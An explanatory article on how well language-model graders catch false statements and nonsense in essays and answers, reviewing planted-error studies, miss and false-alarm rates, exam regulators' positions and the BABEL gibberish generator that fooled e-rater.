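# Can language-model graders detect false claims and nonsense in submitted work?

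## What does a language-model grader do, and what counts as missing an error?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge or evaluator, is an LLM used to score or judge work such as a school essay, an exam answer, a research paper or another model's output. The work it judges, called the submission, may come from a person or a machine.

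Before LLMs, people with a lot of text to grade could use experts or automatic metrics. Experts read carefully, but they were expensive and slow, and they disagreed with each other. Automatic metrics were cheap and consistent, but they mostly counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, so they were poor at assessing meaning. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the LLM grader as a way to combine the strengths of both. Whether it does so depends a good deal on how it grades submissions that contain errors.

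### Setting up a grader

A teacher or researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The prompt usually holds the task, a rubric (the list of what earns and loses marks) and the submission itself. Some prompts add a reference answer, a correct solution for comparison. Without one the model marks blind, from whatever it learned in training. Gu and colleagues write the arrangement as a formula:

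E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the submission, C is the context around it (instructions, rubric, any reference answer), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P_LLM is the model's probability distribution over the text that could come next, and E is the evaluation. The model therefore generates the mark as text, and a simple script picks out the number. The grader doesn't look up claims in outside sources unless its builder has added that step. Small changes to the wording of the prompt can change the result.

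The evaluation may be a score (from 1 to 3 or from 0 to 100, for example), a yes-or-no verdict (such as whether a source article supports a given sentence), or a preference between two texts. The format affects whether the result can reveal an error. If two essays rest on the same false claim and the prompt allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, the grader has to pick a winner, and the result doesn't show that the claim is false. Many set-ups also ask for feedback to the writer and a written explanation of the judgement, which can show whether the grader noticed a fault.

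What counts as an error depends on the rubric. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes two older traditions of automated marking. Systems for short answers award marks for correct content and ignore the quality of the writing, whereas systems for essays mostly score the writing and ignore the content, using short pieces of about 300 words, often from tests of English as an additional language. An essay system that gives full marks to a well-written falsehood has applied its rubric correctly. A grader can miss an error only if its task includes checking content correctness, meaning whether the submission's claims are true and its reasoning holds.

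### Where people use LLM graders

Much of the research on LLM graders comes from AI development. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use the graders to measure models' performance, to provide a training signal for improving models, and to label data. The measurements feed public leaderboards that rank models, so a grader with poor judgement can put the wrong model first. Academic peer review is another possible use, because the number of papers has grown sharply.

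School exams have higher stakes for individuals and tighter rules. An LLM can act as the main marker, check human marks, or flag unusual answers for review. In England it may not be the sole marker, because Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual (2026) considers AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. A later Ofqual notice, which the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf (BATOD) reposted as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, did not change its regulatory approach.

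### Not noticing, and noticing without lowering the mark

A grader can let a faulty submission through for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A language-model grader may fail to detect a false claim or a bad argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives an example from Polish law. Several models took the qualifying exam for the National Board of Appeal, and both the examining committee and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded their answers. GPT-4o's prompt included the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still largely missed the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee listed. The committee's scores for GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a Polish model, differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's highest and lowest scores differed by 5.

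A grader may also fail to detect nonsense, which is text that is grammatical or sounds learned but has no coherent meaning. A grader that compares statements with facts from its training data may catch "Water boils at 50 °C at sea level", because the correct boiling point appears there many times. But it could go through a page of sentences like "The boiling point of water refracts its own sovereign modality" without finding an error, because they make no claim to check.

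A grader can also identify an error but hardly lower the mark. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams and had LLMs mark them against the teachers' rubric. One student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its period and increasing intervals, and prove an inequality about it. In the second line of the simplification, the student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so everything after that line concerned the wrong function. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14. The grader, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the slip and labelled it a major error, but gave 11. It had applied the familiar rule that a student should not lose marks twice for one mistake well beyond what the rubric allowed. Mao and colleagues attribute such misgrading more to scoring policy than to error detection.

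However, people disagree about how many marks an error should lose. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer in which the candidate reasoned about a good-faith exception without naming the section of the code that contains it. One examiner treated the omission as decisive and gave a score of 1. The other two were more lenient, and the exam regulations do not settle who was right. Three LLM graders, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro, each named the missing section and lowered the answer by a single tier, which is hard to call a failure. A grader can be faulted for noticing an error without lowering the mark only where the mark scheme specifies the deduction, as it did for the trigonometry answer.

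Among older models, failing to notice mistakes seems to have been the larger problem. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) put known mistakes into good answers. Where the score had not changed, they searched the graders' written explanations for any mention of a mistake. Some explanations mentioned one, but a large share of the mistakes neither changed the score nor appeared in the explanation.

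### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates measure how well a grader tells faulty work from sound work. The miss rate is the share of faulty submissions that the grader passes without flagging the fault. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound submissions that it flags as faulty.

Suppose a grader reads 200 essays, and 20 of them rest on a false central claim.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
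|---|---|---|---|
| False central claim | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The grader catches 6 faulty essays and correctly passes 176 sound ones, so it is right about 182 of the 200 essays, or 91%. That is only one percentage point better than a grader that flagged nothing, which would be right about 180, or 90%. The grader misses 14 of the 20 faulty essays, a miss rate of 70%. Its false-alarm rate is only about 2% (4 of the 180 sound essays), but a teacher who acted on all 10 of its flags without checking would be wrong about 4 of them.

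Overall accuracy misleads in this way whenever faulty work is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing, with 1,000 model responses of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B was more accurate overall, at 90% compared with 85%, although it missed 36 violations and Judge A missed 20.

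Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound items passed. Judge A scores 0.81 on this measure and Judge B scores 0.75. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J, an older statistic defined as the share of faulty items caught minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It is 0.61 for Judge A, 0.49 for Judge B, and 0.28 for the essay grader discussed above. Both measures give equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. That suits Collot and colleagues, who want to compare how often different models misbehave, but a school that has to defend every accusation of error might reasonably prefer Judge B.

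J also shows how far a grader blurs real differences. If a share *x* of the submissions is faulty, the share that the grader flags is

*y* = (1 − miss rate) × *x* + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − *x*)

and a true difference between two groups shrinks by the factor J. Give the essay grader one class in which 10% of the essays are faulty and another in which 50% are. It will flag about 5% of the essays in the better class and 16% in the worse one, so a gap of 40 points comes out as 11.

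The raw share of work that a grader passes is therefore a biased measure of quality, and it can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This grader overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. Evaluators can estimate both error rates from a sample that people have also marked, then use them to estimate the true share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report how often the grader judges sound answers correctly and how often it judges faulty ones correctly. It adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can make the worse model appear better.

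A low miss rate alone proves little, because a grader that marks down nearly every answer will also have one. Doddapaneni and colleagues included 516 altered answers that deserved no penalty, many of them plain rewordings of a good answer. With a reference answer in the prompt, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave full marks to at most 5% of the answers with mistakes in any category, which made it look like the best grader in the test. But it also marked down most of the harmless alterations, giving full marks to only 13% of them.

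A grader may flag a faulty submission without having found the fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested two open models on answers that relied on a clause no longer in force, and gave them both the old and new versions of the document. When any objection counted as a catch, Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62% of the faulty answers and Gemma caught 76%. When the objection had to identify the clause as out of date, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. Both models also flagged many of the matching correct answers. The stricter count depends on judging what reason the grader gave, and a human annotator and the scoring program agreed on only 35 of 50 replies.

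### What agreement with human markers can hide

Early research on LLM graders mostly left out these rates and measured how closely the grader's marks matched human ones. Exam bodies do the same. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital assessment, cites a project with "more than 91% agreement" with benchmark marking across tens of thousands of responses. The project sent responses to a person when the system's confidence was low, which is a safeguard if the system is unsure about the answers it gets wrong. The statement doesn't give a miss rate, which could be high despite this agreement, since the grader that missed 70% of the faulty essays was also right 91% of the time.

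A marker can even get the average right while ranking the essays in reverse order. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, and a marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average is 16 in both cases and the spread is identical, so comparing only those two figures would show perfect agreement.

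The property that has gone wrong is rank-order agreement, how far the grader puts submissions in the same order of quality as human markers do. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). When there are no ties, it comes from the difference *d* between each essay's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

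The differences for the five essays are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/120 = −1.

Rank order is the test that matters when marks decide who passes or gets a place, but it doesn't show whether the grader catches errors. If one essay in ten rests on a false claim, a grader can treat that essay as sound, rank the other nine well, and still get a high correlation.

Human marks are an imperfect standard for judging LLM graders. They can be quite good in mathematics. When a second evaluator re-marked 50 of the exam answers collected by Mao and colleagues, the two marks were identical for 82% and never differed by two points or more. Even there, the researchers corrected teachers' marks that were wrong or unreasonable. Human marks are a worse standard for loosely defined qualities. Chehbouni and colleagues found that studies using the same well-known set of human ratings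 of news summaries gave their LLM graders differing definitions of "fluency", or none, and different scales from the one the human raters had used. This makes it hard to interpret a correlation between the LLM and human scores.

Williamson stresses that agreement with human marks does not by itself show that a marking system is valid, and that a system designed to replicate human marking may replicate its flaws. If a tired examiner overlooks a false claim, a grader that catches it will agree less with the examiner's mark than a grader that also misses it. The 200-essay example avoided this problem only by assuming that somebody knew for certain which 20 essays were faulty. Researchers get close to that certainty by planting a known mistake in a sound submission and checking whether the mark falls. Somebody still has to confirm that each planted mistake deserves a lower mark. Doddapaneni and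 colleagues had people check every altered answer that GPT-4 Turbo produced, because some of the supposed errors turned out to be harmless.

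## How often do graders miss false statements in answers and essays?

In 2024 tests with planted errors, leading models missed more than half of the factual errors in single answers. Models from 2025 do far better when they compare a false answer with a correct one, but they still do poorly on some subtler errors. There is much less evidence about how well they grade one answer on its own. Nearly all the tests use short answers written by language models, so the results may not apply to student essays.

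### Planted errors in 2024

Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write long answers to 500 prompts and then damage them in 22 ways. Some changes affected grammar, layout or arithmetic. Others put a factual error in 483 answers, such as "Poland" changed to "London" or the year 1987 changed to 1887.

In the simplest setup, the grader saw one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and gave a mark with an explanation. An error counted as missed if the false answer did not get a lower mark than the original answer. GPT-4 Turbo missed 54% of the factual errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro 73%, Claude 3 Opus 84% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 88% (425 of 483).

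Even these figures may overstate the graders' ability to detect false statements. GPT-4 Turbo also changed its mark for 29% of the harmless alterations, so some of the lower marks it gave to false answers were probably due to chance.

GPT-4 Turbo did much better with a reference answer, but the test was also easier, because any mark below 10 out of 10 now counted as catching a false answer. It gave full marks to 11% of the false answers and a 9 to another 22%. Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading, gave full marks to 62% of the false answers even with a reference answer and a rubric written for the type of task.

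The experiment gives no human miss rate to compare with the 54%, though a hurried teacher would surely miss some wrong dates too. The people who vetted the planted errors could see what had changed, so they did not have to find the errors themselves.

### What changed with newer models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, ran a similar test on seven models released in 2024 and 2025. They took 2,092 questions from medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Each question came with a correct answer, usually a few sentences long, and a faulty one that GPT-4o had written. Each model had to choose the better answer and was given every pair in both orders.

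Each faulty answer contained one of four kinds of error, with 523 examples of each:

- a false detail, such as an invented name, mechanism, statistic or reference
- reversed logic, such as swapping cause and effect
- an overclaim, which turns a cautious statement into an absolute one
- an omission, which removes an essential condition, such as a warning about who should not take a drug

The table gives the percentage of choices that were correct. A grader that guessed would score about 50%.

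| Grader | False detail | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 88 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 86 |

Because guessing earns half the marks, these percentages overstate how many errors the graders recognised. Suppose a grader recognises a share *k* of the errors and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

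*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1

By this rough calculation, GPT-4o missed 40% of the false details and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about 6%. Both models judged the same pairs, so this is good evidence that graders improved between 2024 and 2025.

When the graders chose correctly, it was usually for the right reason. Li and colleagues took 100 explanations of correct choices from each model and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether each one identified the planted error. It found that 622 of the 700 did. A person reviewed 120 of these checks and disagreed with 10, each time because they thought Claude should have accepted an explanation it rejected.

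The miss rate depends heavily on which model writes the errors. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new faulty answers to 200 of the questions, using the same instructions GPT-4o had followed. Accuracy on false details fell by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself and by 40 points for Llama-3.3-70B, with the other models in between, even though GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. The ranking of the graders on false details did not change, so a test like this may be more useful for choosing a grader than for predicting how many errors it will miss.

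Graders also did worse when neither answer was perfect. In another 139 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the better answer and some merits to the worse one, leaving the planted error in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 81% of the 39 pairs with a false detail. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, chose correctly in only 42% and 27%, so they preferred the false answer more often than not. The sample is small and people might disagree about some of the pairs, but they are more realistic, since real submissions are rarely flawless apart from a single error.

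Errors that a model makes by itself may be harder to catch than planted ones. Li and colleagues also tested the graders on JudgeBench, an older collection of difficult questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer from the same model. On its 154 knowledge questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 85% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79% and GPT-4o 61%. By the calculation above, even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recognise about 30% of the wrong answers. The questions differ from those in the planted-error test, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

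### Marking one answer and choosing between two

The 2025 models got their best results when choosing between two answers, which is usually easier than marking one because the differences between the answers show where an error might be. If one text dates an event to 1776 and the other to 1781, at least one date is wrong. A grader given only the second text has no such discrepancy to prompt a check. A school that marks essays has no corrected copy of each one for the grader to compare.

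Doddapaneni and colleagues had models grade the same answers in two ways, either marking a single answer or comparing the false answer with the original. GPT-4 Turbo missed 54% of factual errors when marking and 46% when comparing under similarly plain instructions. More detailed instructions lowered its miss rate for comparisons to 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% when marking and 58% when comparing under detailed instructions.

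These comparisons were stricter than those in the 2026 test. The grader could rate the two answers equal, and a result counted as a catch only if the grader preferred the original in both orders. With the detailed instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the false answer in both orders in only 2 of 483 pairs. It rated the answers equal in 68 pairs, and in 128 its verdict changed with the order. If each comparison had been run only once, some of those 128 would have counted as catches.

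Newer models are more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer in both orders 95% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 61% for GPT-4o mini. These figures cover all four kinds of error and include versions that Li and colleagues had polished or lengthened.

The more recent evidence on marking one answer at a time comes from smaller models. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 in which six open models marked answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question had five answers. The first was a faithful paraphrase of the correct answer, and each one after it was more false than the last. The graders had the correct answer for reference.

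The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure whether marks fell as errors accumulated. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order by number of errors and by mark, minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A perfect grader would score −1 here, because more errors should mean a lower mark. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 and Prometheus 2 scored −0.70. If there were no ties, they would have put about 93% and 85% of the pairs in the right order, respectively.

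A grader can put answers in the right order and still give them the wrong marks. Prometheus 2 often marked correct answers down too far and false ones too little. It is also debatable how many marks an answer should lose for some of the errors. One question asked who the United States won its independence from. The first false version of the answer still named the British and changed only the date of the Declaration of Independence, to August 5. Only the last version replaced the British with the Spanish. A teacher who wanted just the name of the country could reasonably give the earlier versions full marks, and Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes leave the core fact intact.

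### Which errors get through

The 2024 experiment gives the most detailed comparison between kinds of error. The table shows the percentage of errors that each grader missed. The last column covers comparisons under detailed instructions.

| Planted error | GPT-4 Turbo, one answer | Gemini 1.5 Pro, one answer | Claude 3 Opus, one answer | GPT-4 Turbo, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 23 | 43 | 40 | 27 |
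| Fact replaced by its opposite | 46 | 65 | 81 | 27 |
| Wrong name | 51 | 63 | 75 | 28 |
| Fact replaced by a similar false one | 51 | 70 | 85 | 39 |
| New false statement added | 56 | 78 | 85 | 36 |
| Wrong number | 59 | 85 | 89 | 40 |
| Important fact removed | 64 | 81 | 88 | 87 |
| Wrong assumption about the task | 85 | 69 | 88 | 98 |

Graders caught errors in calculations far more often than wrong numbers in factual prose. A grader can redo a sum from what is on the page, but it can check a date only against what it learned in training. In mathematics, detection also depended on where the error was. When correct working led to a wrong final answer, GPT-4 Turbo missed 44% of the errors and Claude 3 Opus missed 64%.

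All three graders caught wrong names somewhat more often than wrong numbers. The gap was 8 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 22 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test had 87 wrong names and 74 wrong numbers, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance.

In the 2026 test, every grader did better on reversed logic than on false details, GPT-4o mini by 21 points. Reversed logic included swapping cause and effect, but also other changes, such as treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one. In the 2024 test, facts replaced with their opposites were also among the easier factual errors to catch. Reversed claims may be easier to catch because they often clash with the sentences around them, whereas a made-up statistic can fit in.

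**Invented sources.** Li and colleagues counted invented references as false details, along with made-up names, mechanisms and statistics. False details were the hardest of the four kinds for five of the seven graders. The researchers did not publish a separate figure for references, so it is unclear whether graders miss them more or less often than made-up statistics.

An answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, an accurate description of a drug may be dangerous if it leaves out who should not take it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best grader overall in the 2026 test, but the worst at noticing such omissions. Five of the seven graders chose correctly in fewer than 40% of the 30 omission pairs in which both answers had flaws. GPT-4 Turbo had the same weakness in 2024, missing 64% of removed facts when it marked single answers and 87% when it compared two.

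The 2024 experiment's closest test of false premises used 81 answers that made a wrong assumption about what the prompt asked for. GPT-4 Turbo missed 85% of them when it graded answers one at a time. When it compared each faulty answer with the original under detailed instructions, it preferred the faulty one in 65 of the 81 pairs, whichever was shown first, and the original in 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better, preferring the faulty answer in 20 pairs and the original in 25.

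There is also a much more favourable result. In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026), the researchers gave models questions that contained false facts and used an LLM grader to judge the replies. One reply, for example, had to make clear that the Northern Irish politician David Trimble had not won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Two people judged 100 of the replies as well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

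κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two markers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.877 between the two people on accuracy, and 0.936 between the people and the grader. The second figure is inflated because the researchers first removed the replies on which the two people disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

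Checking whether a short reply corrects a false fact is also easier than finding an unstated false premise in several pages of argument. None of these experiments included a whole essay based on a false premise, so they don't show how often a grader would notice one.

### Comparisons with human markers

Planted errors are artificial, so it also helps to compare model graders with human graders on work that contains its writers' own errors. The studies that do this are small, and they measure differences in marks instead of miss rates.

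Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. The chatbot ran on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions as 0, 1 or 2 for correctness. GPT-5.4 is newer than any grader in the planted-error tests above. Its prompt included the policy passages the chatbot had used and three marked examples.

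GPT-5.4 gave an average mark of 1.44 for correctness, while the three human graders gave 1.24. Over the whole test, it awarded about 9 more marks than they did, out of a possible 86. Even the most lenient human grader averaged only 1.30. GPT-5.4 matched the median human mark on only 18 of the 43 answers, and kappa (in a version that gives partial credit for marks one point apart) was 0.144. The human graders agreed with each other much more, with an average kappa of 0.60, although all three gave the same mark to only 56% of the answers.

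The grader agreed more closely with people on a second set of answers, from an uncompressed version of the same chatbot. The people gave these an average of 1.43, and kappa rose to 0.463, with matching marks on 30 of the 43. Farinas and colleagues think that the grader agrees more closely with people when the answers are better. If so, it would be less reliable when the chatbot makes more mistakes, which is when a university most needs a reliable grader. The grader also recorded a much smaller improvement between the two versions than the people did, so it understated how much quality the university would lose by running the cheaper, compressed one. But the versions differed in more than compression, and with 43 answers in each set, a few different marks could change kappa noticeably.

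The Polish appeal-board exam described earlier is an even smaller sample. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik each wrote one judgment on the same case, and none reached the pass mark. GPT-4o's oversights are hard to blame on a mark scheme that overweights style. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 30 of the 100 marks were for finding and applying the right legal provisions, 30 were for analysing the facts, and only 10 were for legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style. GPT-4o could therefore have deducted many marks for bad law or weak reasoning. These are three answers to one case, graded by a 2024 model, so they show only that a grader of this kind can go wrong.

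There is far more research on clinical text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026, in which LLM graders assessed things like diagnoses, summaries of patient records and answers to medical questions. In the studies that compared graders with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task.

As with the 200 essays, good overall agreement can hide serious misses when dangerous errors are rare. The review found relatively few studies of the areas where a miss could do the most harm. Of the 54 studies on clinical decisions, 19 dealt with diagnosis and screening, 8 with treatment and only 5 with clinical safety and quality. Many of the results also come from older graders, since GPT-4o was the most common, appearing in 34 studies. Only 6 of the 134 studies had the grader retrieve outside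 evidence, such as clinical guidelines or patient records, before grading.

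## Can graders tell when a text means nothing?

Whether graders can tell depends on the kind of nonsense. In 2026, when researchers paired students' answers with the wrong questions, an LLM-based scoring system took away about two-thirds of the marks above the minimum. But OpenAI's GPT-5 models have rated almost meaningless sentences highly for literary quality. Researchers have studied nonsense less than false statements, and the best-documented failures come from essay-scoring software older than LLMs.

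### Top marks for gibberish

Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years demonstrating faults in essay-scoring software. Its defenders answered that an expert writer could fool the software but a student couldn't. Perelman responded by trying to fool it with a computer program less intelligent than any student, which he built with three colleagues and describes in *BABEL Generator*. The program took a few keywords and produced an essay of grammatical sentences full of rare words. One such sentence was "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

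Perelman's main target was e-rater, a program from Educational Testing Service (ETS). E-rater supplies one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for graduate-school applicants. Perelman submitted BABEL essays to an ETS practice site, and e-rater scored 38 of them out of 6. It gave 16 essays a 6, 18 essays a 5 and the other 4 essays a 4. Length seems to have affected the scores, since the essays that got a 4 were the shortest, all under 540 words, and every essay that got a 6 had at least 896. E-rater did not score one other essay, apparently because its 1,071 words exceeded the limit.

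Researchers at ETS found the same weakness on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) used BABEL to generate more than 100,000 essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most essays a 4 or 5 and attached no warnings. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many of the scores to 3, which was still far higher than the essays deserved.

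The cause lies in how e-rater calculates a score. It measures about a dozen features of the writing, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*f*ₖ

Each *f* is a feature, such as sentence variety or the number of spelling errors, and each *b* is a weight. BABEL essays have long words, varied sentences, many linking phrases and no spelling mistakes, so the sum is high. The formula has no term for whether the sentences mean anything, and it doesn't check whether a real writer would ever produce that combination of values.

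A BABEL essay probably wouldn't have earned a top mark on the real GRE, because a person also marks each essay. When e-rater's score is far from the human one, ETS sends the essay to another expert and usually discards e-rater's score.

### How the ETS detector worked

Cahill and colleagues then built a detector for BABEL essays out of the features that e-rater already measured. They first compared the BABEL essays with real ones that had received similar e-rater scores. For each feature they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

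*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of BABEL essays with a value of *x* or less, and *F*₂(*x*) is the corresponding share of real essays. *D* is 0 if the two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives the range of *D* across five writing tasks.

| Feature | *D* |
|---|---|
| Sophistication of vocabulary | 1.00 |
| Overall grammaticality | 0.97–1.00 |
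| Lexical complexity | 0.97–0.99 |
| Word combinations and prepositions | 0.93–0.99 |
| Discourse coherence | 0.22–0.88 |
| Organisation | 0.39–0.77 |
| Development | 0.26–0.77 |
| Mechanics, such as spelling | 0.21–0.37 |

The detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify an essay and then vote. Cahill and colleagues trained it on 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest. It classified all 21,851 BABEL essays and all 19,409 real essays correctly.

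They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams to measure how often it raised false alarms. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800, by the paper's task-by-task count (the abstract's figure of 76 covers a single task). Human markers had judged 58 of the flagged essays unscorable and given 31 the lowest mark, so hardly any competent writers would have been affected.

These results are excellent, but they apply to the output of one program. The detector worked because BABEL's vocabulary is unlike anything students write. Discourse coherence, the feature closest to meaning, separated the two groups much less well, and on one task it hardly separated them. Cahill and colleagues point out that a BABEL sentence like "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" makes no more sense with "rowdy" and "greed" in place of the rarer words. A nonsense essay in plainer words might well have got past the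 detector.

For that reason they also tried a more general measure, based on how closely the words in an essay are related. A program called word2vec represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The measure is the average similarity between every pair of content words in the essay:

*C* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of content words, and *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the lists for two of them. The cosine is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Depending on the task, *C* averaged 0.092 to 0.096 for BABEL essays and 0.103 to 0.135 for real ones. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive real ones. The overlap was much larger on the fifth, which asked students to summarise and compare two sources.

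This measure doesn't depend on rare words, but it isn't affected by word order either, because it averages over every pair of words. Someone could rearrange the words of a good essay into nonsense without changing *C*.

Perelman's reply, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could run BABEL during an exam. Test-preparation companies, however, know e-rater's weaknesses and teach students to exploit them. The reply adds that the new version of e-rater still appeared to reward complex nonsense, and concludes that such software is unsuitable for high-stakes exams.

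Cahill and colleagues had already accepted that students were unlikely to write like BABEL, so the disagreement is about milder nonsense. They cite an earlier experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. 80–90% of e-rater's scores didn't change. This is some evidence against Perelman, but swapping in synonyms leaves most of an essay's meaning intact.

Other software of the period did worse. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) altered high-school essays and scored them with five models, none of them a modern LLM. Changing up to a quarter of an essay with unrelated content didn't lower the scores, and on average it raised them. The researchers also asked 200 people to score altered essays, and they took off about 3 to 4 points on a 10-point scale. The models' scores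 ranged from 1 point higher to 2 points lower, depending on the alteration. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they knew the original essay's score.

### ChatGPT on BABEL, and GPT-5 on literary nonsense

An LLM should have a better chance than e-rater of recognizing nonsense, since it processes words in context and can comment on what they mean. In *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the blog Curmudgucation, the education writer Peter Greene asked the free version of ChatGPT to rewrite and evaluate some saved BABEL passages.

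ChatGPT flagged many problems in the text. It marked "expedited" as the wrong word for a sentence about warfare, labeled a later passage "semantically unstable", and pointed out that the brain does not receive "neutrinos for irascibility". But it also praised the text's "strong philosophical ambition" and rewrote each passage as smooth prose with a meaning the original didn't have.

Greene concludes that ChatGPT can't tell human expression from an imitation of it. ChatGPT's replies support a milder criticism. It found many of the faults, but treated them as poor word choices by a writer who had something to say. Greene didn't ask for a mark, so the trial doesn't show how much the faults would have lowered it. The trial does suggest a risk for grading, because a model that fills in a missing argument might then give the writer credit for it.

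Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate texts out of 10 for literary quality. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report from the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes the experiment. Heilig started with three short, plain sentences about a man who walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, with more ornate and unrelated vocabulary, until the text was almost pure nonsense (a typical phrase is "eschaton pooling in existential void"). The models rated each version, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

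The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. The report doesn't give the scores, so the size of the difference is unclear, and it doesn't describe any ratings from human readers. A reader judging literary quality could also defend preferring a strange sentence to the plain text, because the plain text is dull and some admired poetry makes little literal sense.

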